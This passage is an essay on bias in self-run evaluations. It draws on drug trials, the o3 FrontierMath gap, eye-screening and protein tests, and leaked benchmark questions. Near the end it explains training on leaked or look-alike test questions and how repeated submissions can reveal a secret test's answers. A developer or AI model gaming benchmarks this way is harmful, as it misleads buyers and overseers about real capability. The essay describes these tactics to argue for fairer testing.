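Chance alone could produce some of this pattern. If five methods are equally good and which one scores highest on each measure is random, a new method has a 20% chance of coming first on any one measure, but only a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of coming first on all three of three measures. An author who calculates ten measures and reports only the best result has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of coming first at least once. Real measures overlap, so the true odds are less extreme. *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological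 Computational Research* recommends using several criteria partly because a method rarely beats the others on all of them.

The survey's results could also arise without bias. Researchers tend to work on a method until it beats the existing ones, and to drop it if it never does, so published methods should usually win even in unbiased tests. Peters, Brenner and colleagues (2018), in *Putting benchmarks in their rightful place*, write that essentially every paper introducing a method claims it is better than all others, and that not all of these claims can be correct. But most of them could be correct if each new method improved on the last. It would be better evidence of bias if two rivals tested the same pair of products and each found its own to be better.

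The Simply Statistics blog post *The self-assessment trap* (2011) recounts an anecdote from a genomics meeting where several speakers presented software for matching short stretches of DNA. Each speaker ranked their own program first and a program called Bowtie second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was probably the best, because each speaker had adjusted the test to suit their own program but had no reason to favour Bowtie. Readers of AI results can likewise ignore each developer's score for its own model and compare the scores it gives other developers' models.

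### How an honest test can favour the tester

Developers know their own model well and often spend months adjusting it. Suppose Models J and K are equally good, each averaging 80% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across groups of settings. J's developer tries 20 groups of settings and keeps the best, which will typically score about 2.8 points above the average. K runs on its default settings and scores 80%. J's apparent lead of 2.8 points is as large as many of the gains that papers present as meaningful advances.

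Mistakes can also go uncorrected for longer in a rival's results. A developer will probably look for a bug when its own model scores surprisingly badly, but may see no reason to when a rival's model does.

Testers can choose the data as well as the measures after seeing some results. Simply Statistics notes that statisticians often test methods on simulated data, which are easy to adjust. For example, someone whose method works best on data without outliers can simulate data that have none.

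A weak baseline makes any method look good. *How Not to Be a Bioinformatician*, a satirical guide, advises readers to compare their algorithm with methods more than a decade old. A less obvious way to weaken a baseline is to run a current method badly, as most of the papers on solving equations with machine learning seem to have done.

Developers may also leave poor results unpublished. A developer may test a model on 20 benchmarks and announce the results of only eight, or try several private versions on a public leaderboard and reveal only the best one.

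Full disclosure would expose old baselines and hidden failures, but it couldn't show what Model K would have scored with as much tuning as Model J.

### When each sponsor's drug wins

Drug companies have tested the same pairs of products and reached opposite conclusions. For *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) collected 42 reports of head-to-head trials of newer schizophrenia drugs. Drug companies had at least partly funded 33 of them. Heres and colleagues removed the drug names and doses from 30 of the sponsored abstracts, then asked two doctors, who did not know the sponsors, which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors agreed every time, and they picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. The sponsor's drug won in 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts, so peer review made no visible difference.

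California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company’s Treatments* gives the results for the two drugs that the companies had compared most often.

| Sponsor | Trials favouring olanzapine | Trials favouring risperidone |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly, which makes olanzapine | 5 | 0 |
| Janssen, which makes risperidone | 1 | 3 |

Olanzapine won six of these nine trials, but the sponsor's drug won eight, so picking the sponsor's drug predicts the winner better than always picking olanzapine. Improvements in the drugs can't explain this, because both rows compare the same drugs.

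The trials differed in their doses, however. By the mid-1990s, researchers had evidence that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more side effects without working better. Trials sponsored by its manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg. Competitors' trials consistently used higher doses, and some allowed up to 12 mg. Trials comparing other drugs with olanzapine often capped it at 15 mg, although Heres and colleagues considered 20 mg its most effective dose.

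The choice of patients may have mattered too. Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when several newer drugs entered trials against it. Patients who had already taken risperidone without success would probably do badly on it again, but the reports seldom said whether the trials had excluded them.

Some trials aimed only to show that a drug was about as good as its rival, and their standard for this was very low. They accepted a drug as equivalent if they could show that it had just over 60% of the rival's effect. If the rival reduced a symptom score by 20 points, a reduction of a little over 12 points would be enough.

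Better reporting would have fixed some of the problems in these trials, such as brief or missing accounts of unfavourable results. But Heres and colleagues could criticise the doses only because the reports disclosed them, and they still could not tell how much the doses had affected any result. They concluded that only a "remake" of the trial without the suspect feature could show this. Readers of AI results face the same difficulty even when reports disclose the settings.

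Heres and colleagues call their analysis of the causes speculative. The two researchers who looked for bias knew who had sponsored each trial, and most of the problems they found were subtle and didn't suggest intent to mislead. Companies may also have chosen to study outcomes on which they expected to win, such as weight gain, in which case two trials with opposite winners could both be right.

If two rivals have each tested the same pair of products, a reader can sometimes estimate the advantage of being the tester. Suppose the developer of Model L reports that L leads Model M by six points, while M's developer reports that M leads by two. Let *g* be L's true lead and *h* the advantage that each developer gets from running the test:

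- g + h = 6
- g − h = −2

Adding the equations gives *g* = 2, and then *h* = 4. L is better, but by much less than its developer reported. This calculation assumes that both developers have the same advantage and used the same benchmark, so a single independent test would be far more convincing.

### A publicly funded comparison

Pooling the existing trials did not settle which antipsychotic to use. *Efficacy and safety of atypical antipsychotic drugs (quetiapine, risperidone, aripiprazole and paliperidone)* describes a Cochrane systematic review that combined two short trials of olanzapine and risperidone with 548 patients. Patients improved equally often on both drugs, but in a single year-long trial, relapse or readmission to hospital was about twice as common with risperidone. Johnsen and Jørgensen (2008), in *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics*, report that reviews of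 conventional trials could not establish which newer drug doctors should prefer in normal practice, and that researchers wanted longer trials closer to everyday care.

The US National Institute of Mental Health paid for a trial of this kind, the Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness (CATIE). It enrolled 1,493 patients at 57 sites and followed them for up to 18 months. Doctors and patients did not know which drug each patient was taking. The main measure was how long patients stayed on their drug, because people tend to stop taking a drug that doesn't work or has bad side effects.

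| Drug | Patients who stopped taking it within 18 months |
|---|---|
| Olanzapine | 64% |
| Risperidone | 74% |
| Perphenazine | 75% |
| Ziprasidone | 79% |
| Quetiapine | 82% |

Olanzapine did best on this measure, so Eli Lilly's trials may have been correct in finding its drug better than risperidone. But olanzapine also caused the most weight gain, so a patient at risk of diabetes might reasonably choose another drug.

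More surprisingly, an old and cheap drug called perphenazine did about as well as most of the newer ones. A company that wants to sell a new drug has little reason to pay for a comparison like that. Companies that sell AI models have just as little reason to test them against a much cheaper alternative that might be good enough.

Critics also faulted the independent trial for allowing up to 30 mg of olanzapine a day, above the usual maximum of 20 mg, which may have helped olanzapine. Public funding removed the sponsor's interest in the result, but the choice of doses could still affect it.

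### Comparisons by people with no method in the race

Statisticians call a comparison by disinterested researchers a *neutral comparison study*. *Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice*, an analysis of biology software, uses three criteria proposed by the statistician Anne-Laure Boulesteix:

- The main purpose of the article is to compare methods, not to introduce a new one.
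- The authors are reasonably neutral, which generally means that they did not help develop any of the methods.
- The test data and the measures are sensible. The data should be independent of any that the developers used for training.

A study can meet the first two criteria and still be poor, for example if researchers with no stake in the result test every method on data that some developers used for training. The analysis also excluded comparisons of three or fewer programs and those with inaccessible results. It found that neither the number of citations a program had nor the journal that published it was a good sign of its accuracy. Buyers therefore can't safely rely on a method's reputation instead of a neutral test.

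Neutrality matters most when the tester has the most freedom. In *Benchmarking in cluster analysis*, Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues (2018) discuss software that sorts items into groups when nobody knows the right groups in advance. A company might use it to divide customers into types. There is usually no answer key for counting errors, so testers have to decide what makes one grouping better than another. Van Mechelen and colleagues write that researchers very often propose new methods without a sound comparison with older ones, and call for neutral studies of existing methods. Many uses of language models involve a similar problem, since there is no answer key for a good summary or a helpful conversation.

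### The benchmarks that AI developers highlight

AI developers now announce most of their results in press releases and blog posts, where they can choose which benchmarks to show. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted in 139 model releases in 2025. Only a few, such as the science test GPQA Diamond, were widely used.

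| How widely developers highlighted a benchmark | Share of the 231 |
|---|---|
| In only one release | 38.5% |
| In several releases, all from one developer | 24.7% |
| In releases from at least two developers | 36.8% |

A benchmark that appears in only one release doesn't help readers compare the released model with anything outside that release. If only one developer uses a benchmark, even repeatedly, the results can show whether its models are improving, but not how they compare with a rival's unless the developer tests the rival's models too. Of the benchmarks, 63.2% fall into one of these two groups, so readers can rarely check one developer's comparison against another's. Developers also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, depending on the story they wanted to tell.

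These figures don't show that developers hid bad results. A company that specialises in video has good reason to highlight video benchmarks that others ignore. The percentages are also shares of benchmarks, not of reported scores, and the popular benchmarks appear in many releases. But choosing which benchmarks to report can be enough to mislead readers. If two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks and each scores higher on ten, both developers can truthfully publish a table in which their own model leads on every benchmark listed.

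Narrowing the subject to programming doesn't solve the problem. *SLR-Eval* (2026) examined 39 releases from six leading developers between October 2025 and October 2026 and found 26 different public coding benchmarks, counting versions of the same benchmark as one. In 24 of the 26, each task specifies what the software should do, and the model only has to implement it. None of the benchmarks' public descriptions mentioned tasks that require judging whether the specified behaviour is a good idea. *SLR-Eval* introduces a benchmark about designing specifications, so its creators have an interest in pointing out this gap, but programmers do have to make such judgements.

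### Two scores for o3

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its model o3 had scored more than 25% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, tested the public version of o3 after its release in April 2025 and got about 10%.

Epoch AI suggested several innocent reasons for the difference. OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or let the model reason for longer. The two groups had also used different versions of the benchmark, with 180 problems in OpenAI's test and 290 in Epoch AI's. OpenAI staff said the company had adjusted the public model for speed and everyday use, so it wasn't the same model as in December.

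Chance is a poor explanation for the gap of about 15 points, since the standard error of the gap with 180 and 290 problems is only about 3.7 points. The change of problems can't easily account for all of it either. A score of 25% on the first version means o3 solved about 45 problems. If the second version included all of those, solving them again would have given o3 at least 15.5%, even if it had failed everything else.

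The other two reasons are more plausible, and neither assumes that anyone was dishonest. OpenAI's December chart even included a lower score, close to the one Epoch AI later found. The headline figure showed roughly what an early version of o3 could do with a lot of computing power, while Epoch AI's figure was closer to what a customer would get. But someone who compared OpenAI's 25% with Epoch AI's score for a rival would have greatly overestimated o3. Fuller disclosure could have warned them, but they needed Epoch AI's test to get a comparable score.

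### When outsiders do worse

One argument for self-assessment is that developers often know best how to run their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly ten points higher on SWE-bench Pro in one scaffold than in another, and an outsider could easily have picked the worse one. A badly run independent test may therefore be less accurate than a biased test by the developer.

The drug trials support this reply to some extent. Heres and colleagues found that many of the industry's trials met high standards, with careful randomisation, regular audits and researchers who knew the drug well. The nine trials without company funding had between 9 and 113 patients per group. If about half the patients respond to each drug, the standard error of the difference in response rates is about 24 percentage points with 9 patients per group, and about 7 with 113. The smallest trial could therefore have missed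 almost any realistic difference. Heres and colleagues also doubted that public money would ever pay for all the trials that doctors need.

Independent testers of AI face a similar shortage of resources. *Critical assessment in the age of AI* warns that modern AI creates difficult new problems of scale for anyone rigorously testing and comparing methods. A university group may not be able to afford thousands of long runs by an expensive agent.

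Independent testers have funders too. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this arrangement only when OpenAI announced the o3 result. Epoch AI's own test didn't produce a flattering result for OpenAI, but one case can't show that funding never matters.

Most of these objections are reasons to design an independent test carefully, not to leave testing to developers.

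| Problem | Design that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Outsiders run a model badly | The developer recommends settings before the test |
| One model gets more tuning | Every model gets the same number of trial runs, on separate practice questions |
| The tester picks favourable measures or hides failures | The organisers publish the measures beforehand and every result afterwards |
| The baselines are weak | The test includes the current leaders and a cheap alternative |
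| The test is too small | The organisers calculate the necessary number of cases first |
| The funder has a stake | Several parties share the cost, and none can see the answers or block publication |

Asking the developer for settings resembles a proposal by Heres and colleagues, who suggest that a company running a drug trial ask its competitor how to dose the competitor's drug. They would also accept advice from outside experts if the report names them, and would let regulators check for obvious flaws before the trial starts. With AI models, following the developer's advice could create a new imbalance, because a developer might recommend a setting that costs $50 per question. The organisers could run each model twice, once with its developer's settings and once within a common budget. The gap between the two scores would show how much the developer's settings raise the score, and a buyer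 who can't afford those settings could use the score from the budget run.

Developers can also run their own models while someone else scores the results. *Toward better benchmarking* describes this arrangement in cancer genomics. Impartial organisers release one dataset for building the software and may use a second to give participants feedback while they work. They withhold the answers to a third, which they use to score the final submissions. The developers can't blame a poor score on someone else running their model badly, and they can't choose the measure after seeing the results. But the organisers have to make sure that the developers don't give their models extra help, such as a human expert who corrects the answers before submission.

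Withholding data can also limit a funder's influence. Epoch AI withheld some FrontierMath problems from OpenAI. If a model did much worse on those than on equally hard problems that OpenAI had seen, Epoch AI would have good reason to distrust the higher score.

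## What shared tests have shown in other fields

Organisers in several other fields routinely withhold the answers when they test software that screens eyes, predicts protein shapes, designs antibodies or recognises faces. These tests revealed large differences in performance that the published claims had not, but only the protein test produced a clear overall winner.

### Eye screening for diabetes

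Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensing layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness among people of working age. England's health service photographs the eyes of people with diabetes, and its staff grade about 13 million images a year. They send patients to hospital if the damage is *referable*, meaning serious enough for a specialist to assess. Software could save much of this work by picking out the people whose photographs don't need a human grader.

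Published studies suggested that plenty of software was good enough. Zhelev, Peters and colleagues (2023) reviewed 43 studies of 19 systems in *Test accuracy of artificial intelligence-based grading of fundus images in diabetic retinopathy*. All but two of the studies reported a sensitivity of at least 85%, while specificity ranged from 20% to 100%. The reviewers warn that these figures "should not be interpreted as an indication of the comparative accuracy" of the systems.

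The warning was justified, since the share of patients with referable disease ranged from 1% in one study to 47% in another. Only two studies compared systems with each other, and only five were clearly independent of the developer. The definition of disease also varied. In a Dutch study of 898 patients, the IDx-DR system had a sensitivity of 68% under one grading scale and 91% under another, because different patients counted as having referable disease under each scale. Version 2 of the EyeArt system had a specificity of 91% in a large US study and 54% in an English one. A difference between EyeArt's US figure and a rival's English figure might therefore reflect the two countries' patients, cameras and grading rules more than the software.

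In 2021, Lee and colleagues ran seven algorithms from five companies on the same 311,604 images from US veterans. Cleland and colleagues recount that sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%, and that the results were worse than the companies had reported from their own tests. The least sensitive algorithm would miss 49 of every 100 patients with referable disease, and the most sensitive would miss 14. But Lee and colleagues had anonymised the results at the companies' request, so a health service could see that some products were much worse than others but not which ones.

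The common test that Cleland and colleagues propose would avoid this outcome by admitting only companies that agree to be named. Organisers would register the study in advance, as researchers do with clinical trials. Peer reviewers could see the results without the companies' names, which would appear on publication. Cleland and colleagues also want journals to require that studies name the products they test. They want regulators to keep searchable databases of approved devices, because organisers currently struggle to find all the eligible ones.

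Two of the nine people who wrote this proposal, Xiaoxuan Liu and Alastair Denniston, also led the development of CONSORT-AI, a reporting standard for clinical trials of AI. They evidently don't think better reporting makes a shared test unnecessary. Most of the others have run such tests themselves, so their recommendation is unsurprising.

### Eight systems in London

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests, which took place in north-east London. The researchers invited 25 companies, and eight took part. They ran the eight systems on 1.2 million images from about 200,000 screening visits. Nobody had used these images to develop any of the systems, and the companies had no access to the human grades.

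An outsider may run a developer's software badly, so the researchers had each company check the installation. Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues (2024), in *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images*, explain that every company first received 6,268 older images without grades. The company ran its software on them, the researchers did the same on their own server, and the two sides compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, the company fixed the software and tried again. Getting from the invitation to a working installation took between 96 and 460 days.

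The results for referable disease, leaving out patients whose photographs human graders couldn't grade, were as follows.

| System | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 60.1% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% |

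The false positives in the table include people with mild retinopathy who didn't need a referral. Among people with no visible retinopathy, the false positive rate ranged from 4.3% for MONA to 61.4% for NEC.

No system had both the highest sensitivity and the fewest false alarms, but a buyer can still rule out three. EyeArt detected more disease and raised fewer false alarms than EyeCheckup or DRISTi, and Remidio beat Retmarker on both measures. Among the remaining five systems, higher sensitivity always came with more false alarms.

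The number of extra human gradings needed to catch one more case varies widely between algorithms. The test included 24,479 visits by patients with referable disease and 171,337 by patients without it. Switching from MONA to EyeArt would catch about 3,400 more cases and send about 45,000 more healthy or mildly affected patients to a human grader, or 13 extra gradings per extra case. Switching from EyeArt to NEC would catch only about 120 more cases and require about 51,000 more gradings, or roughly 400 per extra case. A screening programme could easily decide that the first switch is worthwhile and the second wastes its graders' time.

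The seriousness of the missed cases matters too. Nearly all the patients MONA missed had mild retinopathy and signs of damage near the centre of the retina. Every system detected at least 95.8% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage. The human graders who look at the images first classed 95.8% of these cases as referable, and Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight systems did at least as well. But the software got credit for flagging any retinopathy, and the same graders noticed some retinopathy in 98.4% of the cases. By that more comparable standard, five of the eight systems did slightly worse than the graders.

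Even the ranking on sensitivity alone depended on how the researchers scored patients with ungradable photographs. NEC came first when they left those patients out. When they counted them as needing referral, as the programme normally does, EyeArt came first with 97.8% and NEC fell to 95.9%.

The systems' ranking also changed between groups of patients. EyeArt had a lower false positive rate than DRISTi among white patients (35.8% versus 54.4%) but a higher one among Black patients (48.1% versus 37.8%). Testing one system at a time on a less diverse population could not have revealed this reversal. For the most serious disease, though, sensitivity differed little between ethnic groups.

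A programme could try to choose a system by applying its existing standards. England expects human graders to detect more than 85% of referable cases and to clear more than 80% of patients without referable disease. Only Remidio met both standards. However, the standard for false alarms exists to prevent unnecessary hospital visits, and Rudnicka and colleagues would use the software only to decide whose photographs need a human grader. A false alarm would then take a few minutes of a grader's time instead of causing a hospital visit, so a much higher rate could be acceptable. Depending on the system, this arrangement would reduce the number of screening visits that need human grading by 26% to 77%.

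The most important gap is the 17 companies that did not take part. Fajtl and colleagues list reasons for withdrawing, including a company's lack of confidence that its software would do well on these images. The eight systems in the table may therefore be better than the market as a whole.

### The same products in Tanzania

Three of the London companies also took part in a second named comparison. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a test on 2,068 photographs of 689 people with diabetes in the Kilimanjaro region. The researchers identified 26 systems, but only four met the criteria and had makers who agreed to publication. Graders from the English screening programme supplied the reference diagnoses.

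The most sensitive system, Remidio's Medios AI, had the lowest specificity, and the least sensitive, OphtAI, had the highest. The fourth system, SELENA+, came second on sensitivity and third on specificity. Again, no system was best overall, and the researchers had not designed the study to find one that was.

The comparison with London is more surprising. The London sensitivities below include patients with ungradable photographs, as the Tanzanian ones do.

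| | Sensitivity, London | Sensitivity, Tanzania | False positive rate, London | False positive rate, Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OphtAI | 83.5% | 83.9% | 25.5% | 21.0% |
| Remidio | 80.3% | 93.7% | 19.1% | 29.7% |
| MONA | 75.2% | 89.5% | 13.5% | 23.2% |

OphtAI was the most sensitive of the three in London and the least sensitive in Tanzania. Remidio and MONA detected far more disease in Tanzania than in London but also raised more false alarms, which would happen if the software flagged patients more readily there. The cause could be the patients, the cameras, newer versions of the software or a different software setting. In London, six of the eight systems had a second approved setting that gave fewer false alarms but missed more disease. A Tanzanian clinic that used the London results to find the most sensitive of these three products would have picked the wrong one.

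This supports the sceptics' view that a ranking holds only for the conditions of the test, and Zhelev and colleagues' recommendation to test software where doctors will use it. The choice of system mattered less for proliferative disease, since three of the Tanzanian systems found all 93 cases and SELENA+ missed one. But 93 cases are too few to be sure, because a system that misses 3% of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of finding all 93.

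The products also differed in ways that accuracy figures don't measure. Medios AI works offline as standard, which may matter more to a rural clinic than a few points of sensitivity.

### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so researchers have long tried to predict it from the order of the amino acids. In the early 1990s they had no common way to tell whose predictions were best. Erasmus, Spector and colleagues write in *AIntibody* (2024) that researchers judged methods ad hoc.

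A blind test replaced these judgements in 1994. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) takes place every two years and works as follows:

1. Laboratories that have measured a protein's shape withhold the result and give the organisers the amino acid sequence.
2. The organisers post the sequence. Fully automatic programs have three days to submit a prediction, and teams that include human experts have three weeks.
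3. Each team can submit up to five predictions for a protein, but has to say which is its main one.
4. An independent panel compares the predictions with the measured shape, without knowing who made them.

Progress was gradual until AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, won by a wide margin in 2018 and again in 2020. Its median score in 2020 was 92.4 out of 100, on a scale where about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement.

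AlphaFold's CASP score was more credible than the same score would have been from DeepMind's own test. AlphaFold couldn't have seen the answers in training, because they were not public. DeepMind couldn't choose easy proteins or run rival programs badly, because the organisers chose the proteins and the rival teams submitted their own predictions. DeepMind also couldn't make several attempts and report only the best, because the panel gave priority to the main prediction. Other scientists therefore had good evidence that the method worked before DeepMind published its full description.

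CASP could name a winner partly because it judged entries mainly on how closely the predicted protein shape matched the measured one. A team could improve on this without making more errors of some other kind. AlphaFold's lead was also large enough that a small change in the scoring would not have altered the result.

The result didn't settle which method is best today. By 2024 AlphaFold had not entered again, while other teams had built new methods on its design. A shared test can also disappear if nobody keeps it going. Erasmus and colleagues mention two similar contests for predicting the structure of antibodies, the later of which took place by 2014.

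### Designing antibodies

Antibodies are proteins that bind to a particular target, such as part of a virus, and many modern medicines are antibodies. Six loops near the tips of an antibody do most of the binding. Dozens of AI methods now design these loops, but their published scores are very hard to compare.

*CHIMERA-BENCH* (Ahmed, Taj and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers trained their methods on different versions of the same database and tested them on sets of antibodies that didn't overlap. They also used the same names for different measurements. For example, the number of parts of an antibody that touch its target depends on how close counts as touching. Some papers used 4.5 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and others up to 6.6, which makes contacts easier to find.

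Another measure is the typical distance between the predicted and true positions of a loop's atoms. Some researchers first move and rotate the predicted loop to fit the true one as closely as possible, which leaves only errors in the loop's shape. Others skip that step, so their figures also include errors in its position.

Ahmed and colleagues retrained 11 methods on the same data and scored them with the same software. The results for four of the methods show how much the choice of measure matters.

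| Method | Amino acids matching the real antibody | Error in loop shape (ångströms) | Error where the antibody meets its target (ångströms) | Match with the intended binding site (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAD | 37% | 1.75 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| dyMEAN | 37% | 2.22 | 2.68 | 0.23 |
| DiffAb | 23% | 2.49 | 1.56 | 0.20 |
| AbODE | 26% | 1.07 | 11.35 | 0.07 |

AbODE had the smallest error in loop shape of all 11 methods but by far the largest error where the antibody meets its target, because it put well-shaped loops in the wrong place. Its developers could have truthfully reported only the loop-shape error and made AbODE look like the best method. RAAD placed its loops best, while dyMEAN was best at reaching the intended part of the target.

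These results have two important limits. Ahmed and colleagues ran each method with its default settings, which may suit some methods better than others. They also scored the designs by comparing them with existing antibodies. A design could bind just as well as the existing antibody despite differing a lot from it, or fail to bind despite resembling it closely, so only laboratory tests can show whether a design binds.

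The AIntibody contest sent designs to laboratories. Its organisers, Erasmus and colleagues, modelled it on CASP and chose a target on the virus that causes COVID-19. In the three parts of the first contest, entrants had to improve an existing antibody, pick the tightest binders from a long list of candidates, and design antibodies that were not on the list. They had 14 days, too little time to make and test the antibodies themselves. One company would then produce up to 1,000 of the designs and pass them on under code numbers to other companies, which would measure how tightly they bound and whether they were suitable for manufacture. An antibody had to pass at least three of five manufacturing tests, so that nobody could win with one that bound tightly but was useless as a medicine.

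The contest also included a strong baseline of antibodies that laboratories had already developed from the same starting material by conventional methods. The organisers kept the best of these secret from the entrants who had to improve an existing antibody. The results would therefore show both which AI method did best and whether AI could beat ordinary laboratory work.

Aureka (2026) announced in August, after the full results were published in *Nature Biotechnology*, that it had won and that AI design had surpassed the best experimental result. A company's win in a blind contest deserves more trust than a claim based on its own tests, because the company could not choose the target, the measurements or the laboratory. But the contest covered a single target, and the organisers had picked one with so much public data that AI had the best possible chance of success. The win is weaker evidence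 of how well AI would do on a target that few people have studied.

The contest's plan also kept individual results anonymous. Each entrant would see its own rank and could decide whether to disclose it. This may have encouraged companies to enter, but it allows selective reporting. The winner can issue a press release, and a company that came near the bottom can keep advertising its method without mentioning the contest. A drug company choosing between two methods would be in much the same position as the health services that read Lee and colleagues' anonymous results.

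*Ginkgo Datapoints Antibody Developability Competition outcomes* (2026) describes a larger blind contest, in which 113 teams tried to predict five properties that help determine whether an antibody can become a practical medicine. The teams built their models with public data on 246 antibodies, and the organisers scored their predictions for 80 others whose results were secret. Scores were consistently higher on the public antibodies than on the other 80, even though the teams had used a standard method of testing models on data held back from training.

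Different teams won for different properties. The scores below measure how well a predicted ranking of the antibodies matched the real one, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Property | Best score |
|---|---|
| Tendency to avoid water | 0.71 |
| Stability when heated | 0.39 |
| Tendency to stick to unintended targets | 0.36 |
| Tendency to clump together | 0.34 |
| Amount that cells produce | 0.31 |

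The lowest of these scores is barely evidence of skill. With 80 antibodies, the score of a random ranking has a standard error of about 0.11, so if all 113 teams had guessed at random, the luckiest would typically have scored nearly 0.3. Luck may explain somewhat less than this, because some teams may not have tried to predict every property and teams with similar methods would make similar guesses. Still, a company that won for the last property could truthfully advertise first place among more than a hundred teams with a method that was hardly better than guessing. The best score for avoiding water is much too high to be luck.

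### Recognising faces

A test can compare face recognition products that trade one kind of error for another. The software can fail to match two photographs of the same person, or wrongly match photographs of two different people. A developer can reduce either error by accepting more of the other. Two companies can therefore both advertise very low error rates by choosing different settings or reporting different errors.

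NIST has tested face recognition software for more than two decades. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on its own computers with photographs the developers don't have. It publishes the results by name. To compare the algorithms, NIST adjusts each one so that it wrongly matches photographs of different people at the same low rate, such as one pair in a million. It then measures how often each algorithm fails to match photographs of the same person. IntelliVision claimed that its software was among the most accurate, but its results on this second measure contradicted the claim.

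Developers can submit new versions of their algorithms, so the rankings keep changing. NIST also ranks the algorithms separately on several kinds of photograph, including visa photographs, police mugshots and pictures from border crossings. These rankings differ because an algorithm that does well on posed portraits may do worse on people walking past a camera.

In 2019, NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs to see whether accuracy varied with sex, age and race. Many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training photographs may be part of the cause. Developers could have run similar checks on their own products, but few had enough photographs to measure such rare errors in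 every group, and none could have tested nearly 200 algorithms under the same conditions.

### When a test can name a winner

In the more convincing of these tests, one organisation scored all the entrants on cases they had not seen before. These tests differed in whether they published the entrants' names and whether one entrant did better than the rest.

| Test | Were the answers secret? | Did the organisers name the entrants? | Was there one clear winner? |
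|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening, London | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eye screening, Tanzania | Yes | Yes | No |
| CASP, 2018 and 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes, AlphaFold |
| CHIMERA-Bench | No | Yes | No |
| AIntibody | Yes | No, according to the plan | Possibly a different one for each part |
| Face recognition, NIST | Yes | Yes | No, the order varies with the photographs |

Keeping the answers secret and using a neutral scorer makes test results credible, but those results won't necessarily show that one product is best at everything. AlphaFold won CASP outright because it was far ahead on the main measure. In eye screening, somebody has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more case before naming a best product.

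Organisers could make that decision easier by borrowing NIST's method. A screening programme would work out how many photographs its graders can handle. The organisers would then adjust every system until it flagged that many, and rank the systems by how much disease they caught. This would give a single ranking for that programme, though a programme with more graders might get a different one. The makers would have to let the organisers adjust their software, and regulators would have to approve the new settings before anyone used them on patients.

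## Can a shared benchmark stay fair once developers compete on it?

The organisers of CASP and the London eye-screening test kept the answers secret and gave entrants little chance to practise on the cases. On most benchmarks for general-purpose AI models, however, developers test one model after another on the same questions, many of which are online, and first place can attract customers and investors.

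A developer can rise in a ranking by building a better model or by preparing its model for the test. Preparation distorts the comparison only if some models gain more from it than others. If training on leaked questions adds five points to every model's score, all the scores are too high but the order is still right. If it adds ten points to one model's score and none to another's, a shared evaluation can mislead readers as badly as two separate reports.

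### Leaked questions

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and one model can solve 70% of them without having trained on the answers. Its training data included 100 of the questions with their answers, and it memorized them all. It gets those 100 right plus 70% of the other 400, for a total of 380, or 76%. A model that solves 74% without having trained on any of the questions ranks lower, although it is better at solving them.

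Developers can look for such overlaps before training. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking first for identical passages, then for near-copies, and then for tasks that were the same in substance. This is practical for 1,535 tasks but much harder for the huge collections of web text used to train general-purpose models.

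*Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (2025) says that most developers publish no figures on overlap and that outsiders can't check for it without the training data. If the first developer reported its score on the 400 questions that hadn't leaked, which is 70%, readers would see the models in the right order, as long as those questions were about as hard as the rest.

A model can also benefit from practice without having seen any of the test questions. If its developer trains it on thousands of similar problems in the same format, it will probably do better than an equally capable model that hasn't been trained on that format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task, and argue that it may explain why one family of models seems better than another. Searching for copied questions wouldn't detect it, and keeping the questions secret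 wouldn't prevent it.

Questions are also hard to keep secret from the developers. Many commercial models run only on the developer's servers, so a tester has to send the questions there. After the first run, secrecy depends on the developer's promise not to keep or use the questions.

### Fitting a model to a secret test

Unlimited submissions can reveal the answers to a secret test even if nobody sees the questions. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the organisers report only the total score. Someone submits random answers, then changes the first answer and submits again. Whether the score rises or falls shows which answer is right. By repeating this for each question, they can learn every answer in about 100 submissions.

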